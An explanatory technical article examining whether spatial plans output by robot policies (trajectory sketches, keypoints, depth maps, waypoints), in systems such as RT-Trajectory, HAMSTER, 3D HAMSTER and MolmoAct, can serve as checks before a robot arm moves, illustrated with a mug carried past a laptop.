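# Trajectory sketches, keypoints and depth maps as checkable plans for robot policies

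## What a robot policy can show before it moves

A robot policy is the program, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into motor commands. Most policies go straight from camera image to movement, so a bystander can't tell where the arm is going until it moves. Some first output a spatial plan, which is a set of positions that describe an intended motion or goal, such as a line across the camera image or a few marked points. The plan exists before the motors turn, so it could serve as a safety check. Ranjay Krishna leads computer vision research at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which developed the MolmoAct policy. He argued in The AI Economy's *Ai2 Bets on MolmoAct to Help Robots Navigate the Real World* that people know how the robot will move before it does, and so could stop or redirect it. Whether they can rely on the plan depends on what it contains and how it connects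 to the motors.

### Policies, models and action chunks

Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write a policy as π(A | o), the probability of an action chunk A given an observation o. The observation consists of the camera images, the instruction in words, and the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper. An action chunk is a short sequence of motor commands that the policy outputs at once and the robot then executes. In *MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a chunk lasts one second, or 30 commands on an arm that takes 30 a second. Each command gives either a target for every joint or a target pose for the end effector, the working end of the arm, usually a gripper. Many policies start from random noise, so two runs from the same image can produce slightly different motions.

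Most policies that output spatial plans grew out of vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text or other tokens. *Molmo 3* (Wiggers, 2026) presents a current family of VLMs with open weights and some ability to locate things in three dimensions. Given a photograph of a desk, a VLM can name the laptop and explain the risk of putting coffee near it, but it cannot move a robot arm. *MolmoAct* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) explains that a VLM can offer only a high-level plan for the scene because it has no representation of the robot's action space or dynamics.

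Engineers make a vision-language-action model (VLA) by further training a vision-language model on recorded robot demonstrations until it outputs robot actions. Google's RT-2, from July 2023, was the first. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how it worked. The model received a camera image and a request, such as moving a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift, and returned a string like "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". Seven of those numbers set the gripper's position, its rotation and how far it opened. The arm moved a few inches, the model received a new image, and the cycle repeated, perhaps dozens of times for one task. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest VLA in November.

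RT-2's numbers are also positions, in a sense, but each target is only a few inches away, so nobody can tell from it whether the arm will later swing over something fragile.

### One network, or a planner and a controller

Before RT-2, Google had split the job. Its VLM PaLM-E produced commands in English, such as "move the blue block to the left", and a second, smaller model on the robot turned the English into motion. RT-2 did away with the smaller model. Both designs survive. Kadam and Parsa call a single network that maps observations to actions monolithic, and they call a system hierarchical when a high-level model passes something readable to a separately trained low-level policy. Slightly simplified, they write the hierarchical case as a product:

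π(A | o) = π_low(A | I, q, z) × π_high(z | I, ℓ)

The planner, π_high, takes the images I and the instruction ℓ and outputs the plan z. The controller, π_low, takes z, the current images and the robot's state q, and outputs the action chunk. In some systems z is a sentence, in others a two-dimensional path or a picture of the goal.

A model with two modules may still produce no plan that people can read. In dual-system models, a slow VLM passes latent features, long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning, to a fast action module. *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) separates these from hierarchical models because people can interpret what passes between the parts of a hierarchical one. A single network can produce a readable plan. Ai2's MolmoAct outputs a depth map, then a path, then actions, and Kadam and Parsa discuss it among the hierarchical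 models even though it is one network. A checker therefore can't rely on the name of the architecture and has to find out what the model outputs and what the motors do with it.

### The mug and the laptop

Suppose a camera with a horizontal field of view of 60 degrees is one metre from a table. A robot arm has to carry a full mug 60 cm across the table, past an open laptop, and must keep the mug at least 10 cm from the laptop. This 10 cm is the minimum allowed clearance, where clearance means the smallest distance between the moving robot, including its load, and something it must not touch.

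At one metre, the camera's view is 2 × 1 m × tan 30° ≈ 1.15 m wide. The carry spans about half the width of the picture, and the 10 cm margin spans just under 9 per cent. These proportions hold only for objects one metre from the lens; a mug that the arm lifts towards the camera looks bigger and seems to travel further.

Suppose the arm moves at 20 cm a second, a sensible pace for a full mug. The carry then takes three seconds, or three one-second chunks. The first chunk covers only the first 20 cm, so it can look harmless whatever the arm does later as it passes the screen. A plan can cover the whole carry, but it may not contain the commands the motors receive, as a chunk does.

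### Traces, keypoints, waypoints and depth maps

A trace is a line of points on the camera image showing where the end effector should go. A trace drawn by a person is usually called a trajectory sketch. In the mug scene, the trace would start at the gripper, bend away from the laptop and end on the far side of the table. (MolmoAct's traces have at most five points, so the bend would be angular.) The trace has no depth, and it follows the gripper, whereas the rule is about the mug. Ai2's announcement of the model, *MolmoAct* (2025), describes such image plans as independent of the robot's body. This makes it easier to train one model on several robots, but the trace leaves out the rest of the arm, including the elbow, which could also hit the laptop.

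A keypoint is a marked point, on an object or in free space, that matters for the task. To move the mug, a robot might use one keypoint on the handle and another on the spot on the table where the mug should go. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) lists handles and contact edges as typical keypoints, and describes newer systems that link keypoints over time to form a trajectory. Two keypoints alone don't specify the route between them, so they can't show whether the mug will hit the laptop nearby.

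A waypoint is one intermediate target on a path, such as a point in the air to one side of the laptop that the gripper has to reach on its way. Waypoints can be given in image coordinates, three-dimensional coordinates or joint coordinates. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses joint coordinates on a two-armed robot. Each waypoint holds a target for all 14 joints, an open or closed setting for each gripper, and the number of control steps the motion should take. A person can't picture the arms' pose from 14 joint angles, but a short program with the robot's dimensions can calculate the position of every part of both arms, including the elbows. No program can do this from a trace alone. The term is used loosely, and Ai2 also calls the points of a trace waypoints.

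A depth map is a picture in which brightness represents distance from the camera. The laptop's raised screen might appear as a pale slab against a darker table. Some models output depth tokens, which are symbols that decode into a coarse map; the reasoning version of MolmoAct2 uses a 10 by 10 grid. A depth map may help someone work out how far a trace passes from the laptop. But it shows only the current scene, so even an accurate map is compatible with any motion, including one that spills coffee on the keyboard.

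### How a plan reaches the motors

A robot policy might display its planned path as a white line that passes well clear of a laptop. The line's usefulness as a check depends on how much it determines the motor commands.

The line showing a robot's planned path may be a side output, which the model produces but does not use to choose its actions. Deleting the line would not change how the arm moves. The line may still be a good forecast, because a network that computes both the line and the actions from the same image may make them agree most of the time. But nothing guarantees that they agree, and they are likely to disagree in unfamiliar scenes, where a checker most needs the line.

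*Afford-VLA* (2026) describes a model that marks the regions of the image where the robot should interact with things. The model condenses these marks into features and feeds them to the part that produces actions, rather than only displaying them to observers. A plan that influences the actions in this way without determining them is a conditioning input. Other examples are MolmoAct's trace and the path drawn for the controller in RT-Trajectory, an earlier Google system.

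A controller can fail to use a plan it receives if its training doesn't require it to. The controller also receives the camera image, and often the instruction. If every combination of image and instruction in the demonstrations leads to a single destination, the network can learn the right motion without the plan. Xie and colleagues found an example in a system they adapted from π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. Erasing the target position from the waypoints barely changed the actions, although a redesigned connection gave the waypoints a real effect.

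When a plan is a binding command, a solver or fixed controller carries it out and has no other source for where to go. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) gives a recent example that comes close to this. To set a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin inside it, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon sends calls such as "goto", "grasp" and "place", with x, y and z coordinates, to ready-made motion routines, which have no target for the arm without those coordinates.

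Even a binding command constrains only what it specifies. A "goto" call sets the gripper's endpoint, but the routine determines most of the path, so a safe endpoint on the far side of the laptop reveals little about whether the gripper will hit the laptop on the way. Argon also works in turns, with a new camera image after each one. The prompt that Rao published allows two to twenty calls, and approving the first does not approve the later ones.

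A checker can often tell these connections apart by redrawing the line around the other side of the laptop and running the robot again from the same start. If the line is a side output, the arm repeats its earlier motion. If it is a conditioning input, the arm may take the new route, move partway towards it, or repeat its earlier motion. If it is a binding command, the arm follows the new route as accurately as the controller allows.

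Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated plan determines the actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) gives a strict definition, under which the policy must generate the action through its stated reasoning, so the image can affect the action only through the plan. A plan used as a conditioning input usually fails this standard by design, because the controller also receives the image directly. Designers have a reason to allow this. Xie and colleagues observe that simply interpolating between waypoints gives no corrections in response to the scene, and a mug that slips in the grip requires one. A controller that fails the strict standard may still follow its plans closely, but only testing that controller can show whether it does.

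### Two questions for a checker

Using a spatial plan as a safety check requires knowing whether the plan breaks a rule and whether the robot will follow it.

To check that the mug stays at least 10 cm from the laptop, the checker needs to know where the line runs in three dimensions, how far the mug sticks out from the gripper, and where the laptop's nearest edge is. It can do this check before the robot moves, but must repeat it for every plan. Whether the robot will follow the plan depends on the system and can't be determined from the line. To find out, someone must either know how the system's parts connect or change some plans and measure how the robot's actions change, preferably before the robot is put to work and again after any retraining.

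Whether a plan is safe and whether the robot follows it are separate questions. A robot that follows its plans exactly will carry the mug over the keyboard if the line goes there. A robot whose line avoids the keyboard may do the same if the line only weakly influences its movements. A less obvious failure occurs when the line crosses the laptop and the checker stops the robot, although the arm would have gone round. After enough of these false alarms, people may well start to approve plans without checking them. Xie and colleagues separate the two questions in their definitions, noting that a waypoint the controller can reach in the time allowed may still lead to a collision or have almost no effect on what the robot does.

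Where the checking effort goes depends on how the plan is connected to the robot's motion. When the plan is a series of "goto" calls, the design nearly settles whether the robot will follow it, so most of the effort goes into checking the geometry, including the path that the routine fills in. If the plan is only a side output, the checker can get every distance right and still have no assurance that the arm will follow it.

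## Paths drawn for a separate controller

Some hierarchical systems pass the controller a path drawn on the camera image. Google DeepMind's RT-Trajectory began this line of work in 2023, mostly with paths that people drew. HAMSTER, from NVIDIA and the University of Washington, used a VLM to draw the path, and 3D HAMSTER, from a group at KAIST in South Korea, added depth. In all three, the path is a conditioning input, so the controller can depart from it. The researchers mostly measured whether the robot finished its task, which doesn't show a checker whether the robot followed the path.

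### Sketches made from recorded motion

A robot trained on natural-language commands to pick up and put down objects will probably fail when asked to fold a towel, even though the arm moves in much the same way. Gu, Kirmani and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *RT-Trajectory* that a drawn line would show this similarity, which the commands leave out.

Training a policy on sketches required tens of thousands of them, each paired with the right motion. Software generated the sketches from about 73,000 existing demonstrations in which people had steered a robot by remote control. The robot had logged the position of its end effector at every time step. The software projected each position into the camera image, using the camera's known position and lens, and joined the points with straight lines on a blank picture. The method assumes that the robot's base and camera stay still throughout the recording.

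A bare line doesn't show which end comes first or where the gripper closes, so Gu and colleagues encoded more information in the image. The red channel records progress through the task as (t + 1)/T, where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. The green channel can record height above the robot's base as (h − h_min)/(h_max − h_min), so a checker needs the lowest and highest heights, h_min and h_max, to convert a shade of green to centimetres. A green circle marks where the gripper takes hold of something, and a blue circle marks where it lets go. The software detects a grasp by comparing the commanded finger position with the measured one. If the fingers close less than commanded, there is something between them.

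The flat sketch has the line, the time coding and the circles. The version that Gu and colleagues call 2.5D adds height.

The controller is a modified RT-1, an earlier Google policy that learned by imitating demonstrations. It takes the six most recent camera images, each with the sketch added as extra colour channels. The weights for those channels start at zero, so the sketch has no effect at first, and the controller learns to use it from the demonstrations. Gu and colleagues also removed the verbal instruction. This helps a checker, because the controller can now infer the task only from the sketch and the camera images.

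When the robot is at work, a person or a program has to supply a new sketch. A person can draw the path with a mouse on the robot's first camera image, click to place the gripper circles and enter heights for a few points, and the software interpolates the rest. Gu and colleagues also made sketches from first-person videos of people doing the task, tracking the thumb and index finger as if they were a gripper. They had a language model write code that outputs a series of three-dimensional poses, which they drew on the image. They also tried a model that generates the sketch directly as a picture, but they give only examples for it and no success rates.

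### Seven unfamiliar tasks

The main experiment tested each policy in 64 trials across seven kinds of task absent from the demonstrations, including folding a towel, picking an object off a chair and swivelling an office chair. RT-1, which takes instructions in words and was trained on the same robot data, succeeded in 16.7 per cent of trials. RT-2, which was also trained on internet data, succeeded in 11.1 per cent, and a version of RT-1 that received a picture of the finished scene succeeded in 26 per cent. With hand-drawn sketches, the flat version succeeded in 50 per cent and the height-coded version in 67 per cent.

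Before that test, Gu and colleagues tried different sketches for each scene on another height-coded policy, within a fixed number of trials, and kept the first one that worked, or the last one if none did. They then ran the policies under test, which they had trained from different random seeds, on the sketches they had kept. The policy that received goal pictures also benefited from this search, because its pictures came from the same runs, but the two that took words did not. So 67 per cent is roughly the success rate for a sketch that a similar policy has usually already followed successfully, and I expect a planner's first sketch to do worse.

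The flat version never picked an object off the chair or swivelled the office chair, while the height-coded version succeeded in 38 and 70 per cent of trials respectively. The flat version did better at restocking a drawer, with 92 per cent against 67, but the single-task figures are rough because Gu and colleagues had prepared only 4 to 12 scenes for each task. A pair of runs from the same starting scene matters more for checking plans. Given the same line on the image, the height-coded policy lifted the object and the flat policy pushed it further away from the camera. Both motions fit the line, but the push would hit a laptop standing behind the object.

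The learned controller can also correct for errors in its sketches. Gu and colleagues compared it with a fixed program that converts the intended poses into joint positions and follows them exactly. On wobbly paths from human videos, the fixed program succeeded in 39 per cent of trials on average, against 76 per cent for the flat version of the learned policy and 88 per cent for the height-coded one. On the straight, precise paths produced by the language model's code, the learned policies had no advantage, succeeding in 50 and 58 per cent of trials against 60 per cent for the fixed program. The learned policy seems to do better on bad paths because it departs from them in response to the camera images. In one run it failed to open a drawer by the handle, as sketched, and then pulled the drawer open by its edge.

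This freedom to depart from the sketch helps a robot that has to open drawers, but it is awkward for anyone who approved the sketch. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their policy only makes its "best effort" to follow the guidance, and they suggest that users may want to mark regions where it must follow more strictly, such as near fragile objects. RT-Trajectory has no such marking, so the policy follows the sketch no more strictly around the laptop than over empty table.

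### HAMSTER's path from a language model

*HAMSTER* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) trains a VLM with 13 billion parameters to produce the path. The model takes one colour image and an instruction, and writes a list of image points with gripper actions between them. Coordinates run from 0 to 1 across the image. For the mug, the list might read (0.24, 0.60), close gripper, (0.50, 0.25), (0.76, 0.60), open gripper. Software then draws the path as a line whose colour changes along its length, with circles for the gripper actions, much as in RT-Trajectory.

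Li and colleagues trained the VLM on 770,000 examples of pointing at things in pictures, 320,000 paths from a simulator covering 81 tasks, and 110,000 paths from existing recordings of real robots. They added 660,000 general questions about images so that the model would keep its wider knowledge. None of this data came from the place where they tested the robot. Recorded paths can have more than a hundred points, so they simplified the paths with an algorithm that drops a point when the remaining straight segments pass close enough to it. This left two to five points for a short task.

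The tolerance for "close enough" was 0.05 in the path's own coordinates. In the mug scene, where the picture is 1.15 m wide at the distance of the table, 5 per cent of the width is almost 6 cm. The paths that the VLM learned to imitate could therefore differ from the real motion by more than half of the 10 cm margin, even before any error by the VLM or the controller. This difference matters a good deal for checking clearance, though it hardly matters for getting a mug from one side of a table to the other.

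The controller is a much smaller policy that works from a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional points measured by a depth camera. Li and colleagues tried two existing designs, RVT-2 and 3D Diffuser Actor, and trained them on 320 demonstrations from their own robot. To encourage the policy to follow the path, they removed the language instruction for RVT-2 and simplified it for 3D Diffuser Actor on the real robot. They also shifted the points of the training paths slightly at random so that the controller could handle errors in the VLM's paths. Presumably, this also trains the controller to treat the path as approximate.

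Li and colleagues compared HAMSTER with OpenVLA, an open single-network VLA they had fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, on 74 tasks with 222 runs per model. They report that HAMSTER scored an average of 20 percentage points higher across seven kinds of unfamiliar condition, a relative gain of 50 per cent. The scores include partial credit, such as a quarter of a point for reaching the right object. By task type, the gain ranged from 6 points (RVT-2 knocking objects over) to 38 points (3D Diffuser Actor pressing buttons). The extra simulated data can't easily explain the gain, since OpenVLA scored slightly lower on basic pick-and-place tasks after training on data from the same simulator (0.54, down from 0.58).

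Adding the paths raised average success on new tasks from 22 to 67 per cent for RVT-2 and from 17 to 73 per cent for 3D Diffuser Actor, according to the *HAMSTER* project page. Gains this large mean that the controllers use the path to identify what to pick up and where to take it, but they don't show that the arm follows the path between those points.

### Who was at fault when HAMSTER failed

Li and colleagues sorted the failures by cause, which few papers on such systems do. A run can fail because the VLM drew a wrong path, because the controller strayed from a correct one, or because the controller followed a correct path but performed the action badly, for example by gripping the object at an angle that let it slip.

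With RVT-2 as the controller, 72 per cent of the failures came from leaving the path and 28 per cent from poorly executed actions. With 3D Diffuser Actor, the shares were 10 and 90 per cent. Each pair adds up to 100, so the breakdown appears to leave out failures caused by wrong paths, and it can't be used to estimate how often a HAMSTER path is wrong. Li and colleagues do describe several causes of wrong paths, including misreading the instructions and choosing the wrong object.

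RVT-2 and 3D Diffuser Actor received paths from the same VLM, but RVT-2 left the path far more often in its failed runs. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is how RVT-2 processes images. It rebuilds the scene and renders it from several virtual viewpoints, which can break a drawn line into fragments, whereas 3D Diffuser Actor works on the original image. In a small experiment that supports this explanation, they gave RVT-2 the path as a separate image instead of drawing it over the camera image. It completed 10 out of 10 trials, up from 7, and 9 out of 10 from a new camera position, up from 4. Testing how well one controller follows paths therefore tells a checker little about another, even if both use the same planner.

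The low share for 3D Diffuser Actor is encouraging, but it is based only on failed runs. If the arm departs from its path and swings the mug over the keyboard, but still sets it down in the right spot, the run counts as a success and is left out of the analysis. Finding such cases requires testing with redrawn paths or comparing the path with the motion in every run.

Li and colleagues say the controller leaves the path partly because the path lacks depth, so a point on the image may be above an object or behind it. They also concede that nothing in the controller's design forces it to follow the line strictly. They list two further limits, which are that a two-dimensional path cannot express force or rotation. The lack of rotation is serious for a full mug, because an arm that carries it upright and an arm that tips it halfway across could trace the same line.

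### Adding depth to each point

When HAMSTER's controller turns the camera image into a point cloud, every pixel of the drawn line gets the depth of the surface behind it. A path that should pass through the air above the table ends up painted on the tabletop. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this the graffiti effect in *3D HAMSTER*. In the mug scene, a line meant to pass 30 cm above the laptop would lie across its keys, and the controller could not distinguish it from a line meant to run along them.

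For each point, Hwang and colleagues' planner outputs two image coordinates and a distance from the camera in metres. The planner is a VLM with 8 billion parameters, smaller than HAMSTER's, and it takes a measured depth map as well as the colour image. During training it also had to reconstruct the depth map from its internal features, which discouraged it from losing geometric information. If the camera's position and lens are known, software can convert each point into a location in the room. The points then join the controller's point cloud, coloured by their order along the path. The controller thins out the cloud to save computation but always keeps the path's points. It may still not act on them.

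They compared three versions of one controller, all trained on the same demonstrations. One was given no path, one HAMSTER's flat path and one their own path. The simulated test covered 11 tasks, with 25 runs for each kind of disturbance, such as changed lighting or a moved camera. On a real arm, they scored partial progress as well as complete success. All figures are percentages.

| Test | No path | Flat path | Path with depth |
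|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, nothing disturbed | 53.8 | 49.5 | 62.9 |
| Simulation, average | 36.6 | 38.8 | 44.8 |
| Simulation, all disturbances at once | 0.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Real arm, pressing buttons | 38 | 60 | 80 |
| Real arm, pouring | 50 | 45 | 68 |
| Real arm, pick and place | 30 | 46 | 62 |

Flat paths did slightly worse than no path in the undisturbed simulation and in pouring. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a distorted path hurts performance even in familiar scenes. The two drops are small and could be partly due to chance, but paths with depth did much better than flat paths in both cases, and height matters in pouring. Depth stops helping when everything changes at once, probably because the planner can no longer find the right object and draws a precise path to the wrong one.

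A path can improve a controller's guidance and still be too inaccurate for someone to check to the centimetre. Hwang and colleagues tested the planner alone on 148 recorded pick-and-place episodes, comparing its grasp and placement points with those of the person who had steered the robot. Both points were within 10 cm in 65.5 per cent of episodes and within 5 cm in 41.9 per cent. Some of the misses may be harmless, since a mug can stand in more than one place. But the test covers only the two ends of the path, so it doesn't show whether the path avoids obstacles in between, such as a laptop.

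The planner's weights are public on the model page for DAVIAN-Robotics' *3D HAMSTER*, so a checker with a depth camera can collect paths for the scenes they care about and inspect them without owning the robot. The limitations Hwang and colleagues list include the need for a depth camera, a single viewpoint that leaves the planner vulnerable when one object hides another, and the restriction to one arm at a table.

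Even a path with depth describes the motion of the gripper, not the mug. *Cairn* (Kratimenos, Daniilidis and Chatzipantazis, 2026) uses a planner that predicts the held object's position and orientation until release, and discards any route that would bring the object too close to its surroundings. At each step, it pulls the actions of an unmodified π0.5 towards the next pose on the route. In 1,941 simulated scenes with moved objects and obstacles, success rose from 24.5 to 95.1 per cent. This kind of route is much closer to what the mug rule needs because it gives the mug's own position and tilt. However, pulling the actions towards the route doesn't guarantee that the robot will follow it, and the route doesn't cover the robot's elbow.

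### How long a path stays valid

A separate planner mainly gives a checker time to inspect the path, since HAMSTER's VLM produces all of it before the arm moves. The planner also runs without a robot, so testing it is inexpensive and can't damage anything. For example, someone could give it a thousand photographs of desks with laptops on them and count how many of its paths cross a keyboard.

The drawback is that the path is based on a single image. HAMSTER normally calls its VLM once per task and draws the same line on every later image. If a colleague slides the laptop 15 cm towards the line after the check, the line stays where it was and remains approved. The controller receives new images and may steer around the laptop, but it then leaves the approved path. Li and colleagues name changes in the scene as a cause of failure, because the system can't adjust the path or find the original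 object again.

The obvious remedy is to call the VLM more often, but each call is slow. *PEEK* (Zhang, Memmel and colleagues, 2025), a system by some of the same researchers, redraws the path at fixed intervals during the task. Each call took 4 to 6 seconds on their hardware, without any effort to speed it up. At 20 cm a second, carrying a mug 60 cm takes only 3 seconds, so the arm must either wait for each new path or finish on the old one. Faster models and chips will shorten the wait.

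PEEK's VLM also marks the parts of the image that matter for the task, and software blacks out the rest before the controller receives it. This should worry a checker, because the mask can hide obstacles. Zhang and colleagues derived the training marks from points that move during a demonstration, which are on the arm and the things it handles. A laptop that stays still has no such points, so the mask may well hide it. Only the path would then keep the arm away from the screen, and the controller could not react if the laptop moved.

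*GAE* (2025) describes a way to replan without stopping the arm. The VLM generates new waypoints while the arm follows the old ones. When the new ones are ready, the software picks the one nearest to where the arm will be, checks that it lies ahead of the arm, and joins the two paths with a smooth curve. This curve is in neither plan and could hit an obstacle that both planned paths avoid, so it needs its own check.

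*ProAct-VLM* (2026) uses a more cautious design, in which a monitor keeps a running record of the objects in the scene. When an object appears or disappears, or the user changes the goal, the monitor halts the arm and requests a new plan from the VLM. This suits a checker better because the arm stops following a plan once the monitor detects that it is out of date. However, the monitor can easily miss smaller changes, such as a laptop shifting by a few centimetres.

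The problem is worse for robots that travel through streets. *WayTrace* (2026) produces a new trace every 1.5 to 3 seconds, and pedestrians and vehicles can move into the robot's way in between. Its designers don't expect even a new trace to avoid every obstacle; it may run close to a pole or straight through a parked bicycle. They leave obstacles to a separate controller that uses the latest depth image five times a second and treats the trace as a direction to head in. A clearance check on the trace would flag bicycles that the robot was going to avoid anyway, and would miss a pedestrian who stepped out after the picture was taken.

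## Traces and depth maps generated inside one model

HAMSTER's planner normally draws one path per task, so the path can go out of date while the arm is still moving. Ai2's MolmoAct (2025) is a single network that generates a new plan each time it chooses actions. This keeps the plan current but leaves a checker little time to inspect it. It is also harder to tell what effect the plan has, because there is no separate controller to test. MolmoAct2, its May 2026 successor, no longer outputs a trace.

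### Depth, then a trace, then actions

Lee and colleagues trained MolmoAct to write its depth map, trace and motor commands as one string of tokens, always in that order.

The depth map uses 100 tokens, one for each cell of a 10 by 10 grid, and each token is one of 128 codes. Each code refers to an entry in a codebook rather than a distance in centimetres. The codebook is a set of standard pieces from which a separate network, a VQVAE, can rebuild an approximate depth map.

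The trace has one to five points, each with a horizontal and a vertical position from 0 to 255. The first point marks where the gripper is now, and the last marks where it should be when the task ends. The points in between are evenly spaced in time. As the arm starts to carry the mug past the laptop, the trace might be (61, 153), (94, 96), (128, 64), (161, 96), (194, 153). All coordinates lie inside the picture, so a trace can't show the gripper leaving it.

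An action for one arm consists of seven numbers, as in RT-2. Each is again a whole number from 0 to 255, because Lee and colleagues split the usual range of each movement into 256 steps.

Once fine-tuned for a particular robot, MolmoAct outputs eight actions at a time. Ai2 recorded its home demonstrations at 15 steps a second. At that rate, a three-second carry takes 45 steps, so the model would generate about six strings, each with its own depth map and trace. The later traces don't have to agree with the first. A person could hardly check all six as the robot moves, though a program could.

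### What the order guarantees

Lee and colleagues write the probability of the whole string as a product of three parts. I is the image, T the instruction, d the depth tokens, τ the trace and a the action:

p(d, τ, a | I, T) = ∏ p(d_i | I, T, d_<i) × ∏ p(τ_j | I, T, d, τ_<j) × ∏ p(a_k | I, T, d, τ, a_<k)

The model generates each part one piece at a time, and a subscript such as "<i" means the pieces already generated in that part. The first product covers the depth tokens (102, including the start and end markers), which depend only on the image and the instruction. The second covers the trace points, which can also depend on the finished depth map. The third covers the action numbers, which can depend on everything before them, including the trace.

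Lee and colleagues conclude that this conditioning ensures that the actions are grounded in the depth map and the planned motion, but it only allows the depth map and trace to influence the actions and doesn't guarantee that they do. The formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any model that writes its string in this order, including one whose actions depend only on the image and the instruction. For such a model, p(a_k | I, T, d, τ, a_<k) would equal p(a_k | I, T, a_<k) for every depth map and trace.

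There is still some reason to expect the trace to influence the actions, because the two came from the same recording in each training string. Suppose one demonstrator carried the mug in front of the laptop and another carried it behind, starting from the same image. Only the trace would then indicate which motion the network should reproduce. If all the demonstrators took the same route, the network could predict the actions without using the trace. The actions may therefore follow the trace closely in some tasks and hardly at all in others, so the trace's influence has to be measured.

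### Labels from two other models

Most robot recordings contain no depth maps or traces, so Lee and colleagues generated both with other models. For depth, they ran every frame through Depth Anything V2, which estimates depth from a single ordinary image. They trained the VQVAE on 10 million depth maps of tabletop scenes and used it to turn each frame's map into 100 codes. MolmoAct was then trained to output these codes from the camera image.

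MolmoAct is therefore trained to reproduce compressed depth estimates from Depth Anything V2, not distances measured by a sensor. If Depth Anything V2 gets the depth of glossy laptop screens wrong, MolmoAct learns to repeat the mistake. Comparing its maps with the training labels won't reveal the error, because the labels contain it too.

To make the traces, Lee and colleagues prompted Molmo, an Ai2 VLM, to "point to the robot gripper" in each frame, then joined up the points. Unlike RT-Trajectory's method, this works on recordings that don't include the camera's position, but each point is a model's guess. Lee and colleagues call Molmo's points accurate and prefer them to those from detectors that draw a box around the gripper, where the points collapse towards the centres of the boxes.

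If Molmo points to the wrong place in the last frame of a recording, every trace from that recording ends in the wrong place, because the label for each time step includes the gripper's position in that frame. Recordings in Ai2's own dataset average 112 steps, so one such error affects an average of 112 labels, while a mistake in a middle frame affects only a handful.

Errors are also likely to cluster where something hides the gripper. If the arm passes behind the laptop's raised screen, Molmo has to estimate the gripper's position without seeing it, just when the mug is closest to the laptop. Lee and colleagues warn that MolmoAct's own traces can also get worse when the front camera can't see the gripper. Each label has at most five points, so even if every point is correct, the straight lines between them may cut across a corner that the real gripper went round.

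### A drawn line takes a different route

Users can steer MolmoAct by marking up to five points on the camera image. Software paints the resulting line onto the image, and the model produces actions from the painted image I⁺:

p(a | I⁺, T) = ∏ p(a_k | I⁺, T, a_<k)

This formula contains neither d nor τ because the model generates no depth map or trace of its own when a user steers it. It learned this mode from separate training examples, in which software had drawn the demonstration's trace onto the image and the model had to output only the action. These made up 40 per cent of the samples in the first stage of training, the same share as the examples with depth, trace and action.

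MolmoAct writes its own trace as a string of numbers after it has processed the image, whereas a user's line is a set of coloured pixels in the image itself. A network could respond strongly to one and weakly to the other, so a robot's success at following drawn lines doesn't show that it follows its own trace. To test that, someone would have to change the numbers in the trace and let the model continue the string from there.

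The difference also matters when a checker rejects a trace and draws a better one, because the robot then acts without its depth map. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that steering doesn't use the model's spatial reasoning. They found that the arm often follows the line across the picture but drifts towards or away from the camera, and that steering doesn't yet work for more complicated tasks. If the camera looks down on the table, drifting away from the camera would lower the mug towards the keyboard.

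### Two bowls and 15 trials

To test steering, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned MolmoAct on demonstrations whose instructions named either a clean bowl or a dirty one. Half of the demonstrations took an ordinary route to the named bowl and half explored other paths to it, so that the model could learn how different traces correspond to different motions.

In each trial, they gave the model an ambiguous instruction such as "pick up the bowl", and it predicted a path towards one of the bowls. They then tried to redirect it to the other bowl, either with a drawn line or with a new instruction from one of ten participants. They also tried new instructions on π0-FAST, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. They ran 15 trials of each method and gave partial credit for moving towards the right bowl or grasping it.

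| Furthest stage reached | Credit | Drawn line, MolmoAct | New instruction, MolmoAct | New instruction, π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifted the right bowl | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Grasped it without lifting it | 0.85 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Moved towards it | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| None of these | 0 | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Average score | | 75% | 41% | 13% |

The 75 per cent is an average score, though Lee and colleagues call it a success rate. The arm lifted the right bowl in only 7 of the 15 trials. The line got the arm moving in the right direction in 14 trials, compared with 9 for the new instructions.

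The comparison probably makes language look worse than it is. The drawn lines had the same form as those in training, but participants had to word their instructions differently from those in training. Both complete lifts with new instructions came from wordings close to the original, "lift up the dirty bowl" and "pick up the bowl that is dirty". Instructions that described the target by its position on the left or by the tissue inside it scored zero. A model trained on more varied instructions might close much of the gap.

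For a safety check, these scores have the same limitation as HAMSTER's, because they depend on which bowl the gripper went for and not on its route. The test shows that a line can change the robot's destination, but not that the robot will follow a detour drawn around a laptop.

### What people voted on

People also judged the traces directly. Ten participants wrote 87 instructions for 30 pictures from the internet, mostly of scenes like those in which robots handle objects. MolmoAct, HAMSTER and two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, each drew traces for these instructions. Participants compared the traces without knowing which model had drawn them, and cast more than 1,000 votes. Lee and colleagues converted the votes into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by their wins and losses. MolmoAct came first by a clear margin, though newer models have since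 replaced both general-purpose ones.

No robot moved in this test. The votes help evaluate a planner by measuring whether a line looks like a sensible way to carry out an instruction, but they don't measure whether the line keeps 10 cm from an obstacle or whether the arm would follow it.

In a second vote, 100 people compared videos of simulated robots given instructions such as "Put the redbull into the bowl". They preferred MolmoAct to SpatialVLA in 58 per cent of comparisons and to OpenVLA in 81 per cent. People judged the trace in the first vote and the motion in this one, so MolmoAct could do well in both even if the robot's motion didn't match its trace.

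### MolmoAct2 drops the trace

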